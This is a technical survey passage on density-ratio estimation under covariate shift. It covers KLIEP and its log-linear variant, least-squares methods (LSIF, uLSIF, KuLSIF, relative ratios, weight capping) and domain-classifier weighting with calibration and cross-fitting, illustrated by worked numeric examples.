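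The kernel width matters a great deal. In their one-dimensional example, the fitted ratio fluctuated strongly with narrow kernels and was too smooth with wide ones. That example suits KLIEP unusually well, because the true ratio can be written as

w(x) = 28.8 · exp(−6(x − 7/3)²),

which is itself a Gaussian bump of width 0.29, centred in a region that contains deployment points. Kernels of about that width can reproduce it almost perfectly. Suppose instead that the width is 0.8 and the centres extend no further right than x = 2.6. In large samples the best fit then puts everything on the single rightmost kernel, an extreme case of sparsity. Its value at x = 7/3 is 4.7 instead of 28.8, its value at x = 1 is 0.67 instead of less than 0.001, and its score is 1.27 nats instead of 2.32. Cross-validating the score on held-out deployment points gives a way to choose the width.

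### What the log score penalises

Log ŵ falls without limit as ŵ approaches zero, so the score drops sharply if ŵ is close to zero at deployment points. Overestimating the ratio elsewhere matters only because the average of ŵ is fixed, which forces lower values at other points.

In the three-category example, cutting the ratio for A from 1/3 to 1/300 and scaling up the other two to restore the average of 1 lowers the score from 0.59 to −0.16, which is worse than using no weights. Yet with the losses from the earlier table, these weights give an estimated deployment loss of 0.45, much closer to the true 0.38 than the unweighted estimate of 0.18. Category A has a low loss and makes up only a fifth of deployment, so underweighting it does limited harm. The log score does not depend on the loss, and it drops sharply when even a tiny weight is wrong by a factor of 100.

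For the same reason, one outlying deployment point can distort the fit. Suppose one of 1,000 deployment inputs in the Gaussian example is miscoded as x = 20 and is not one of the 100 centres. With kernels of width 0.29 and the largest centre at x = 2.6, log ŵ at that point is about −1,800, which lowers the average score from 2.3 to about 0.5. With width 0.8, the score falls only from 1.27 to about 1.0. The wider kernels now score higher, although they fit the other 999 points much worse.

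### The log-linear version

The original algorithm has to go through every deployment input at each step, which is slow when there are millions of them. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, replace the sum of kernels with a normalised exponential,

ŵ(x) = exp(α'ψ(x)) / ((1/n_tr) Σ_i exp(α'ψ(x_i))),

where ψ(x) is a vector of features of x. The exponential is always positive and the denominator makes ŵ average exactly 1 over the training sample. Both constraints disappear, and α and ψ can take any sign. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the score becomes

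α'F − log((1/n_tr) Σ_i exp(α'ψ(x_i))), where F = (1/n_te) Σ_j ψ(x'_j).

The deployment sample now enters only through its mean feature vector F, which takes one pass to compute. This reverses the situation in the original method, where averages summarise the training sample and the fit needs every deployment point. The score is still concave, and its gradient is

F − (1/n_tr) Σ_i ŵ(x_i)ψ(x_i).

At the maximum, the weighted training mean of the features therefore equals their deployment mean. This is also the aim of KMM, but here the weights must follow an exponential formula.

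In the Gaussian example, log w(x) equals 28x − 6x² plus a constant, so the features x and x² are enough to recover the ratio exactly. F then summarises the deployment sample in two numbers. If x is the only feature, the large-sample solution is exp(4x − 6), the same wrong answer that KMM allows when its kernel is too simple. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) notes that the objective closely resembles the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses the KL divergence from q to p as the largest value of E_q[f] − log E_p[exp(f)] over all functions f. The maximum of the objective is therefore an estimate of that divergence.

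Tsuboi and colleagues timed the method, including the choice of settings, with 100 and 1,000 training inputs and between 100 and a million deployment inputs in ten dimensions. Their first algorithm and a logistic domain classifier both became slower as the deployment sample grew. The first algorithm used all the deployment inputs each time it evaluated the score, although α'F would have given the same value. Their second algorithm minimises the squared length of the gradient, which can be computed from F alone, and its running time hardly changed up to a million deployment inputs. The first algorithm was faster for small deployment samples.

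An earlier report with the same title, by Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2007), plots times for single fits on a scale from 0.01 to 10 milliseconds. The unit is probably seconds, since the times include a pass over up to a million inputs with 100 features each, or 800 megabytes in double precision. Tsuboi and colleagues left out the run with a million inputs in 1,000 dimensions because it needed too much memory. Computing F in batches would have avoided the problem.

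They also tested the method on Japanese word segmentation, the task of finding word boundaries in text written without spaces. The training data were 13,000 labelled sentences of everyday conversation, and the deployment data were 53,834 unlabelled sentences from medical texts, with about 300,000 features. The F score combines recall, the share of true words found, with precision, the share of proposed words that are correct.

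| Training method | F score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 92.30 | 90.58 | 94.08 |
| Log-linear KLIEP weights | 94.46 | 94.32 | 94.59 |
| Logistic classifier weights | 93.68 | 94.30 | 93.07 |
| Unweighted, plus 1,000 hand-labelled medical words | 94.43 | 93.49 | 95.39 |

The weights helped about as much as labelling 1,000 words of medical text by hand, and most of the gain was in recall. The result comes from a single task with 1,000 evaluation sentences, so the lead over the logistic classifier may not hold on other data.

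### When the log-linear fit breaks down

With so many features, some probably occur in the medical sentences but never in the conversations. Raising the coefficient of such a feature increases α'F and leaves the second term of the score unchanged, so the score has no maximum. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (Banzato, Drton and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition for a maximum to exist, which is that F must be a weighted average of the training feature vectors with every weight positive.

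They illustrate this with four training inputs that have a single feature, equal to −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the deployment mean is 1, the fit exists and the weights are about 0.48, 0.73, 1.11 and 1.69. As the deployment mean approaches 2, all the weight moves to the last input, and at 2 the score has an upper limit that no fit reaches. At 3 the score is unbounded, because no weighted average of these four inputs can equal 3.

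In high dimensions, F usually falls outside the range that the training inputs can reach, so the fit needs a penalty. A penalty on the squared length of α, which Tsuboi and colleagues use, guarantees a solution, but a penalty on the sum of absolute values does so only if it is strong enough. In simulations comparing two networks of interacting variables, Banzato and colleagues found that a strength recommended in earlier work was too low in up to 90% of runs in some settings.

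Outliers can also distort the estimate more here, because an extreme input can shift F a long way. In *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017) drew 500 points from each of two Gaussian distributions, used products of pairs of coordinates as features, and added one deployment point with every coordinate equal to 10. Each product is 100 at that point, so it shifted every component of F by about 0.2, which was enough to make the estimate useless. Gaussian kernel features would limit the shift to about 0.002, because their values lie between 0 and 1.

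To remedy this, they leave out a chosen fraction of the deployment points, those with the highest fitted ratios, and update the selection at each step of the fit. With 10% left out, accuracy was almost as high as without the outlier. Under covariate shift this is risky, because a point with a high ratio may be a genuine input that is underrepresented in the training data. In the three-category example, trimming 10% of the deployment sample removes only C inputs, which lowers the ratio for C from 5 to 4.4 and the estimated deployment loss from 0.38 to 0.36.

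## Least-squares fitting: LSIF, uLSIF and the relative ratio

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) uses the same model as KLIEP, a weighted sum of m fixed, non-negative functions, ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x), but chooses the coefficients by minimizing squared error. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) introduced both LSIF and uLSIF, an approximation that only requires solving a system of linear equations. uLSIF is still a common default. For example, *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses it through a public Python package. In causal inference, the same objective is known as Riesz regression, and *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) describes versions that use neural networks.

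### How the unknown ratio drops out

LSIF aims to minimise the squared error between ŵ and w, averaged over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives

½E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²]
= ½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_p[w(x)ŵ(x)] + ½E_p[w(x)²]
= ½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)] + ½E_p[w(x)²].

The identity that justified weighting the loss turns the middle term into E_q[ŵ(x)]. As with KLIEP, the term that contains only the unknown ratio does not affect the fit. The other two terms are averages that involve only ŵ, so the two samples can estimate them. This works only because the error is averaged over p; under q, the middle term would be E_q[w(x)ŵ(x)], which still contains w. Kanamori and colleagues note that averaging over p also suits the purpose, because the weights are needed at the training points.

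Substituting the model and replacing the averages with sample averages gives the objective

J(α) = ½α'Hα − h'α, where
H_ll' = (1/n_tr) Σ_i φ_l(x_i)φ_l'(x_i) and h_l = (1/n_te) Σ_j φ_l(x'_j).

H comes from the training points and h from the deployment points. The objective has the same form as KMM's, but H has one row per function instead of one per training point. With the usual 100 Gaussian kernels centred on deployment points, H is a 100 × 100 matrix regardless of sample size.

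With exact averages, the minimum of J is −½E_p[w²], which is about −1.43 in the three-category example and −7.4 in the Gaussian one. A constant weight of 1 gives J = −0.5. In large samples, the effective sample size is n_tr/E_p[w²], so the minimum of J also indicates how much weighting will reduce it.

Squared error gives the most weight to large ratios. In the three-category example, lowering the ratio for C from 5 to 4 raises J by 0.05, while setting the ratio for A to zero raises it by only 0.033.

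### LSIF and its regularisation path

LSIF adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients and keeps them non-negative:

minimise ½α'Hα − h'α + λ Σ_l α_l subject to α_l ≥ 0.

This is a convex quadratic program, and the penalty tends to make many coefficients exactly zero. With one function per category, as in the KLIEP example, H is diagonal with the training shares on its diagonal, and h contains the deployment shares 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The solution is then

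α_l = max(0, h_l − λ)/H_ll.

When λ is 0.5 or more, all three coefficients are zero. As λ falls, C becomes positive below 0.5, B below 0.3 and A below 0.2, and each then grows linearly to the true ratio at λ = 0.

Kanamori and colleagues show that the LSIF solution is piecewise linear in λ, so an efficient algorithm can compute the solutions for all values of λ (the regularisation path) without a quadratic-programming solver. The algorithm starts with λ equal to the largest entry of h, where every coefficient is zero, and lowers λ to each successive value at which a coefficient becomes positive or returns to zero. Finding each breakpoint takes a matrix inversion.

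In practice the path-following proved unreliable. The matrix to be inverted is nearly singular when the kernels are very wide, because they are then almost identical, and also when they are very narrow. A narrow kernel may cover some deployment points but hardly any training points. Raising its coefficient then improves the fit to h while barely increasing the term in H, so the coefficient can become enormous. Kanamori and colleagues ran the algorithm on the Gaussian example with 50 training points, 100 deployment points and 30 evenly spaced kernels. The coefficients reached the millions with a kernel width of 0.1 but stayed below about 15 with a width of 0.3.

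Each breakpoint should lie below the previous one, but rounding errors occasionally reversed the order. Adding a small amount to the diagonal of H helped, but errors still accumulated along the path and were worst at small λ. With narrow kernels, these errors also made the cross-validation scores at small λ inaccurate.

These problems come from the path-following algorithm, not the LSIF objective. A quadratic program with 100 variables is small for a modern solver, so an analyst who wants the constraint can solve it separately for each λ.

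### uLSIF: dropping the constraint

uLSIF drops the non-negativity constraint and penalises the squared coefficients instead:

minimise ½α'Hα − h'α + (λ/2) Σ_l α_l².

The penalty has to change because, without the constraint, a penalty on the plain sum would reward negative coefficients. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(H + λI)α = h,

and the last step replaces any negative coefficients with zero. The leave-one-out cross-validation score has a closed form too, so tuning is also fast.

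In the three-category example with λ = 0, the solution is again the true ratios. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.2/0.7, 0.3/0.4 and 0.5/0.2.

| | True ratio | LSIF, λ = 0.1 | uLSIF, λ = 0.1 | uLSIF, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.87 |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Estimated deployment loss | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

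The uLSIF penalty multiplies each ratio by p/(p + λ), where p is the category's training share. This halves the weight for C but reduces the weight for A by only a seventh, so the shrinkage is strongest where training data are scarce. The weights also no longer average 1. Without rescaling, they give an estimated loss of 0.21, hardly better than the unweighted 0.18. Dividing them by their average raises the estimate to 0.33. KLIEP doesn't need this step because it constrains the weights to average 1. Rescaling the LSIF weights gives 0.41, which is too high, because LSIF's penalty subtracts the same amount from every deployment share and so proportionally reduces A's small share the most.

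The effect of λ depends on the number of kernels, so its value means little on its own. In the Gaussian example, with λ = 0.09 and exact averages, fitting one kernel with exactly the shape of the true ratio gives a height of 4.8 instead of 28.8. With 100 copies of the same kernel, the height is 27.4, because spreading a total over many coefficients makes the sum of their squares small. Rescaling recovers the true ratio in both cases. For a kernel width of 0.3, Kanamori and colleagues used cross-validation to select λ = 0.09 for uLSIF and 0.2 for LSIF.

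### What the shortcut costs

Setting negative coefficients to zero can distort the estimate when the functions overlap. Suppose the model for the three categories has only two functions, a constant and one that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 0, the linear equations give coefficients of 2 and −5/3, so ŵ is 1/3 on A and 2 on both B and C, which is the best this model can do. Replacing −5/3 with zero leaves a weight of 2 everywhere, which after rescaling is the same as no weighting. LSIF does no better, because its constraint rules out the negative coefficient.

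Kanamori and colleagues expect the damage to be limited in practice because the penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero. They derive two bounds on the difference between uLSIF and LSIF, measured as the root-mean-square difference between their weights on the training points, divided by the sum of the uLSIF weights. The comparison uses whichever LSIF penalty brings the two closest.

The simpler bound replaces the difference with the root-mean-square uLSIF weight. It is a poor guide to how close the methods are, because it is only the distance from the uLSIF weights to zero, the value every LSIF weight takes when the penalty is large enough. The bound equals 1/√(n_tr · ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size under the uLSIF weights.

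The sharper bound uses an intermediate problem with LSIF's constraint and uLSIF's penalty. If γ is its solution, the root-mean-square difference is at most

√(λ(S·M − Q)) + D,

where S is the sum of the coefficients in γ, M is the largest of them and Q is the sum of their squares. D is the root-mean-square difference between the intermediate weights and the uLSIF weights. The first term bounds the effect of changing the penalty, and D is the effect of dropping the constraint.

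In the three-category example with λ = 0.1, no coefficient is negative, so D is zero. The first term is 0.44 and the actual difference is 0.35, compared with an average uLSIF weight of 0.65. Changing the penalty alone can therefore have a substantial effect.

In Kanamori and colleagues' experiments on the Gaussian example, the two methods were closest when λ and the kernel width were large, and the sharper bound was fairly tight throughout. The differences look small in their plots because they are divided by the sum of 200 weights. On that scale, 0.005 means the typical difference is as large as the average weight. Still, they found that the two methods gave qualitatively similar estimates, and they used only uLSIF in the rest of their work because it was more stable.

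### Condition numbers

The condition number of a matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures this stability. It limits how much rounding errors can grow when solving linear equations and affects how quickly iterative methods converge. For uLSIF with 100 Gaussian kernels, the eigenvalues of H + λI lie between λ and 100 + λ, so the condition number is at most 1 + 100/λ if λ is positive, but has no such limit if λ = 0. With λ = 0.09 this bound is about 1,100, so rounding loses at most about three of the 16 significant digits in double precision.

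Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2009), in *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation*, extend the comparison to other methods. They study KuLSIF, a version of uLSIF in which ŵ can be any function in the RKHS, with a penalty on its squared norm. To avoid negative weights, they truncate ŵ itself at zero rather than its coefficients. In the example with two functions, this would preserve the correct answer. Truncation also never increases the squared error, because the true ratio is never negative.

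The KuLSIF solution places a kernel with coefficient 1/(λn_te) on every deployment point. The coefficients a of the kernels on the training points solve

(K + n_tr λI)a = −κ/(λn_tr),

where K and κ are the same as in KMM. Solving these equations directly means working with an n_tr × n_tr matrix again, so for large samples an iterative method may be preferable.

KuLSIF's speed depends on how the problem is written. The gradient of its objective is K multiplied by a vector, and removing the factor K gives a reduced problem with the same solution and a much smaller condition number. The authors prove that this reduction is possible only for squared error, and that squared error has the smallest worst-case condition number within a broad family of divergence-based estimators. This is because its curvature does not depend on the ratio, while with the KL divergence the curvature at each training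 point is proportional to the squared ratio.

The table gives their results for equal-sized samples from two ten-dimensional Gaussian distributions whose means differ by 0.5 in each coordinate. The KL estimator is a kernel method related to KLIEP. "KMM for a function" minimises KMM's distance, plus a penalty, over functions in the RKHS instead of over separate weights.

| Method | Condition number, 500 training points | Iterations, 6,000 training points |
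|---|---|---|
| Reduced KuLSIF | 270 | 31 |
| Original KMM, ignoring its constraints | 6.5 million | not tested |
| KuLSIF | 1.7 billion | 47 |
| KL estimator | 13 billion | 669 |
| KMM for a function | 460 billion | 373 |

When KMM is used to estimate a function, it has the largest condition number because it minimises half the squared length of the gradient of the least-squares objective. For a quadratic function, this squares the condition number.

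The iteration counts follow this order only loosely. KuLSIF's condition number is millions of times that of the reduced version, but it needs only about 50% more iterations. The KL estimator needs more iterations than KMM for a function, although its condition number is smaller. One reason for the loose match is that the quasi-Newton optimiser estimates the curvature as it runs. The results support using the reduced form of KuLSIF, but condition numbers alone are a poor guide to running time.

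### The relative ratio

A penalty controls large estimates of w, but w itself may still be very large or unbounded. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, therefore estimate the relative ratio, which Alecsa's version of KMM also allows:

r(x) = q(x)/(αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)) = w(x)/(αw(x) + 1 − α).

Here α is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses, not the vector of coefficients used earlier. With α = 0.1, the relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α = 10. The ratio of 5 for category C then becomes 3.57, and the peak of 28.8 in the Gaussian example becomes 7.6.

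Their method, RuLSIF, averages the squared error over the mixture αq + (1 − α)p instead of over p. As *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) points out, the only change from uLSIF is in the matrix H:

H_ll' = (α/n_te) Σ_j φ_l(x'_j)φ_l'(x'_j) + ((1 − α)/n_tr) Σ_i φ_l(x_i)φ_l'(x_i).

H now penalizes the coefficient of a kernel that covers deployment points but no training points, so the coefficient stays moderate even with little regularization.

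The relative ratio is also less sensitive to chance variation in the training sample. In the earlier example with 20 training inputs, the estimate of w was 10 with one input from C, 5 with two and 3.3 with three. With α = 0.1, the corresponding estimates of r are 5.3, 3.6 and 2.7. If there are no inputs from C, the estimate of r is 10 instead of infinity, but there is no labelled example from C to receive that weight.

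This stability comes from estimating the relative ratio r instead of w. The relative ratio would be the correct weight if the labelled examples were drawn from the mixture, but they come from p, so weighting them by r moves the training distribution only part of the way towards q. The table shows this for the three categories, using exact ratios and rescaling the weights to average 1 before estimating the loss.

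| α | Ratio for A | Ratio for C | Estimated deployment loss | Effective sample size of 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.38 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 0.34 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 162 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 200 |

When α is above zero, the estimated loss has a bias that more data will not remove. But for fitting a model, a larger effective sample size may be worth some bias. Shimodaira's earlier method makes a similar compromise by raising w to a power between 0 and 1, but it needs an estimate of w first, so any errors in that estimate carry over.

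Yamada and colleagues compared the two approaches on activity recognition from the motion sensors of an iPod touch. The training data were 500 labelled examples from 20 users, and the deployment data were 200 unlabelled examples from a new user. The table shows accuracy on 800 further examples from the new user, averaged over 100 runs.

| Task | Unweighted | Relative ratio, α = 0.5 | Square root of w | Full w |
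|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 0.803 | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Walking or cycling | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| Walking or taking a train | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.983 |

The relative ratio did best on all three tasks, though its lead over the next best method was at most 0.012. On the cycling task, both methods that depend on an estimate of w did worse than no weighting. The evidence is limited to one dataset with five features. People also move differently, so the relation between features and activity may have changed for the new user.

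### Getting back to w, or capping it

If the analyst needs w itself, it can be recovered from the relative ratio:

w(x) = (1 − α)r(x)/(1 − αr(x)).

Liu and colleagues use this to estimate unbounded ratios. The RKHS of a bounded kernel contains only bounded functions, so it cannot contain a ratio like −log x on [0, 1], but it can contain the corresponding relative ratio. However, the formula magnifies errors when r is close to 1/α. At the peak of the Gaussian example with α = 0.1, overestimating r by 1 turns a true ratio of 28.8 into an estimate of 56. Liu and colleagues therefore cap the estimate of r at D/(αD + 1 − α) before converting it, so that the estimate of w is at most D. They let D grow with the sample size and prove that the estimate converges under smoothness and moment conditions.

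Another option is to cap the largest ratios and estimate the rest accurately. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) minimise the LSIF objective over functions of the form min(ŵ(x), B), where B is a chosen cap. With exact averages and a flexible enough model, the solution is min(w(x), B), the weight that Segovia-Martín and colleagues give to training inputs. In the three-category example, a cap of B = 3 changes only the ratio for C, whereas the relative ratio also changes the one for A.

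The average weight falls to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the average amount by which the cap lowers the true ratio. The analyst can therefore estimate this bias as 1 minus the average fitted weight, without knowing w. Wang and Goel use this estimate to raise the coverage target in conformal prediction, which compensates for the capped weights. Rescaling the weights to average 1 first would hide the bias.

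Capping during the fit also limits overfitting, unlike capping the weights afterwards. But it makes the problem non-convex even when ŵ is a sum of fixed functions, so uLSIF's linear equations no longer give the solution.

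## Probabilistic domain classifiers

A domain classifier turns density-ratio estimation into binary classification. The analyst labels the training inputs 0 and the deployment inputs 1, pools them, and uses standard classification software to fit a model that predicts s(x), the probability that an input at x has label 1.

### From odds to the density ratio

Let π = n_te/(n_tr + n_te) be the share of deployment inputs in the pooled sample. By Bayes' rule,

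s(x) = πq(x)/(πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

Dividing s(x) by 1 − s(x) cancels the denominator and leaves

s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = (π/(1 − π)) · q(x)/p(x) = (n_te/n_tr) · w(x),

so w(x) = (n_tr/n_te) · s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

In *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer derive the same formula with the labels reversed. They note that Prentice and Pyke used a similar formula in 1979 to estimate disease risks from case-control studies.

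The table shows the correct probabilities for the three-category example, first with equal sample sizes and then with ten times as many deployment inputs as training inputs.

| Category | True ratio | s, equal samples | Odds | s, ten times more deployment inputs | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.98 | 50 |

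In the second case, forgetting the factor n_tr/n_te makes every weight ten times too large, and the estimated deployment loss is 3.8 instead of 0.38. Rescaling the weights to average 1 fixes this, but only if it is done before the weights are changed or used in any other way. For example, capping the weights at 10 would not affect the correct weights, but here it cuts C's weight from 50 to 10, the same as B's, and the estimated loss after rescaling is 0.23. Similarly, if the final model has a penalty of fixed strength, multiplying all the losses by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to them.

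The same problem arises when the analyst clips the probabilities. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, keep them between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the ratio at 99 with equal samples, but at 9.9 with ten times more deployment inputs. Drawing a random subset of the larger sample to match the size of the smaller one, as *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) does, avoids these complications by making the factor 1. The factor is also 1 if the software reweights the two classes to have equal influence, so applying n_tr/n_te as well would be a mistake.

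### Why the probabilities have to be right

A domain classifier can make the right decisions and still give useless weights. With equal sample sizes, probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 for the three categories lead to the same decisions as the correct 0.25, 0.5 and 0.83. But the weights become 0.82, 1 and 1.22, and the estimated deployment loss is 0.20, hardly better than the unweighted estimate of 0.18. Accuracy is therefore a poor criterion for fitting or choosing a domain classifier. The log loss is the usual choice because its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities.

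In *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) make the same point about propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person receives a treatment, given their characteristics. A domain classifier estimates the same kind of quantity, with deployment inputs as the treated group and training inputs as the untreated group.

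Errors in s(x) affect the weight most when s(x) is close to 1. With equal samples, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. At 0.5, the same error of 0.01 changes the weight only from 1 to 1.04. In general, a small error in s changes the odds by about 1/(1 − s)² times as much. The same magnification affects the relative ratio, because s(x) is π times the relative ratio with α = π.

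On average the damage is less severe, because few training points lie where s is close to 1. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove that

E_p|ŵ(x) − w(x)| = (1/π) · E[|ŝ(x) − s(x)|/(1 − ŝ(x))],

where the expectation on the right is over the pooled distribution. One of the two factors of 1/(1 − s) has cancelled. For example, suppose that the classifier gives C a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.83, so its weight is 9 instead of 5. C makes up 30% of the pooled distribution, so the right side is 2 · 0.3 · 0.067/0.1 = 0.4. This equals the average error over the training distribution, which is 0.1 · 4.

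### When the classifier separates the samples

Logistic regression models the log odds that an input came from deployment as a linear function of the features. If a linear boundary completely separates the training inputs from the deployment inputs, scaling up its coefficients always increases the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. As the coefficients grow, the fitted odds go to infinity at the deployment inputs and to zero at the training inputs.

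Rescaling the weights does not fix them, because as the slope grows, the total weight concentrates on the training point nearest the boundary. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the deployment inputs are 3 and 4, and the boundary is at 2.5. With a slope of 1, the training input at 2 gets 67% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 2. With a slope of 5, it gets 99%, and the effective sample size is about 1.

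With many features, the two samples can be separable even if their distributions are identical. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows that for large samples of Gaussian inputs, with balanced labels unrelated to the inputs, a separating boundary almost always exists once the number of features exceeds half the pooled sample size. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution and 1,100 features, logistic regression would therefore find a perfect boundary, although the true ratio is 1 everywhere. Separation takes fewer features when the distributions differ.

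With 200 training inputs, increasing the deployment inputs from 200 to 1,800 raises the threshold only from about 200 features to about 510, because with a 90/10 split the threshold is 0.255 times the pooled sample size. As with log-linear KLIEP, a penalty on the squared coefficients keeps the fit finite, but when the samples are separable, the strength of the penalty largely determines how uneven the weights are.

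### Cross-fitting

A flexible classifier can also fail by memorising labels. Every training point has label 0, so a classifier fitted on that point tends to underestimate the probability that it came from deployment. A decision tree grown until every leaf is pure gives all the training points a weight of zero.

Milder memorisation is harder to notice. Suppose ŝ(x) is the share of deployment inputs among the six pooled points nearest to x, including x itself when x is a training point. In the three-category example with equal samples, on average 5/6 of the other five points near a C training input come from deployment, so ŝ is about 0.69 instead of 0.83, and the weight is 2.3 instead of 5. The weights for A and B fall to 0.26 and 0.71. Rescaling only partly corrects the error because C's weight shrinks the most, and the estimated loss is 0.33 instead of 0.38.

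Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst splits the pooled data into several parts and computes the weights in each part with a classifier fitted on the others. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* uses five-fold cross-fitting. All copies of a repeated input must go in the same part, or the classifier used to weight one copy will have been fitted on another.

Cross-fitting leaves each classifier with less training data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, omits it because its samples are small. Its domain classifier is a penalised logistic regression on word frequencies, which is less prone to memorising the training data than a large tree. But with thousands of words as features and few texts, it could still separate the samples.

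### Recalibration

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 come from deployment, and likewise for every other probability. Recalibration fits a correction to its predictions, preferably on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Calibration prevents weights that are extreme only because the classifier is overconfident. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that if all the true probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, a calibrated model's probabilities do too. In the three-category example with equal samples, no calibrated classifier can give a weight above 5.

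A calibrated classifier can still give individual inputs the wrong weights, because each weight equals the average true ratio over all the training inputs that receive the same prediction. With training and test samples of equal size, a classifier that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its weights are all 1. A classifier that cannot distinguish B from C is calibrated if it assigns both a probability of 2/3. Both inputs then get a weight of 2, and the estimated loss is 0.26 instead of 0.38.

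Most of the evidence on recalibration comes from causal inference, where treated people are usually weighted by 1/s and untreated people by 1/(1 − s). The second weight is the odds plus 1, so in both fields weights can become very large when s is close to 1. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, found in simulations that recalibration reduces the variance of estimates that use these weights, and that it does no harm if the data are split appropriately. They also review earlier work by Gutman and colleagues, in which recalibration helped boosted trees a lot and logistic regression very little. van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, report better treatment-effect estimates after applying a form of isotonic regression to cross-fitted scores.

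Fitting and recalibrating the classifier on separate parts of the data leaves little for either, and Klaassen and colleagues cite reports of unstable results in small samples. An alternative is to compute cross-fitted predictions for all the points and then fit one correction curve to all of them. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that isotonic regression can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A probability of 1 means an infinite weight, so the analyst still has to clip.

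Meghrazi and Li test recalibration directly under covariate shift, in an experiment where they know the true weights. A model sorts dry beans into seven varieties using 16 measurements, with an error rate of 0.087. They draw deployment samples that favour either beans with uncertain predictions or beans with a high value of one shape measurement. The domain classifier is trained on 500 ordinary beans and 1,000 deployment beans, and the weights are applied to a separate set of labelled beans. The table shows the mean squared error of the rescaled weights and the resulting error in the estimated deployment error rate, which is essentially the share of the total weight on misclassified beans. The true deployment error rates are 0.274 for the shift towards uncertain predictions and 0.072 for the shift in the shape measurement.

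| Domain classifier | Hard beans: error in weights | Hard beans: error in estimated rate | One measurement: error in weights | One measurement: error in estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3.17 | −0.081 | 3.30 | −0.011 |
| Boosted trees, Platt scaling | 2.27 | −0.121 | 0.61 | +0.009 |
| Boosted trees, isotonic regression | 2.81 | −0.104 | 1.45 | +0.004 |
| Boosted trees, stopped early | 2.20 | −0.110 | 0.35 | +0.003 |
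| Logistic regression | 2.82 | −0.165 | 0.09 | −0.001 |

Across six shifts, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and early stopping always made the weights more accurate on average and moved the estimated error rate towards the unweighted 0.087. This move improved the estimate when the original weights had overcorrected, as in the shift in one measurement, but worsened it when they had corrected too little, as in the shift towards hard beans. The estimate can get worse even as the weights become more accurate because over 90% of the beans are correctly classified. The average weight error mostly reflects those beans, while the estimated error rate depends on how much weight the misclassified ones receive. Recalibration is therefore worth trying with boosted trees, but a lower weight error doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the deployment loss.

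### Fitting the weights and the predictor together

The usual procedure fits the domain classifier first and then trains the final predictor on the weighted examples. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer proposed fitting both at once, first in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2007) and then in the longer 2009 paper. With u as the coefficients of a logistic domain classifier and θ as those of the predictor, the objective is

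minimise over u and θ:
(n_tr/n_te) Σ_i exp(u'x_i) · ℓ(y_i θ'x_i) + Σ_k log(1 + exp(−t_k u'x_k)) + λ_u‖u‖² + λ_θ‖θ‖².

The first sum is the predictor's weighted loss on the training examples, whose labels y_i are 1 or −1. The second is the domain classifier's log loss over the pooled sample, where t_k is 1 for deployment inputs and −1 for training inputs. Bickel and colleagues derive this objective by seeking the jointly most probable values of u and θ given the data. They consider fitting u first and then θ a further approximation.

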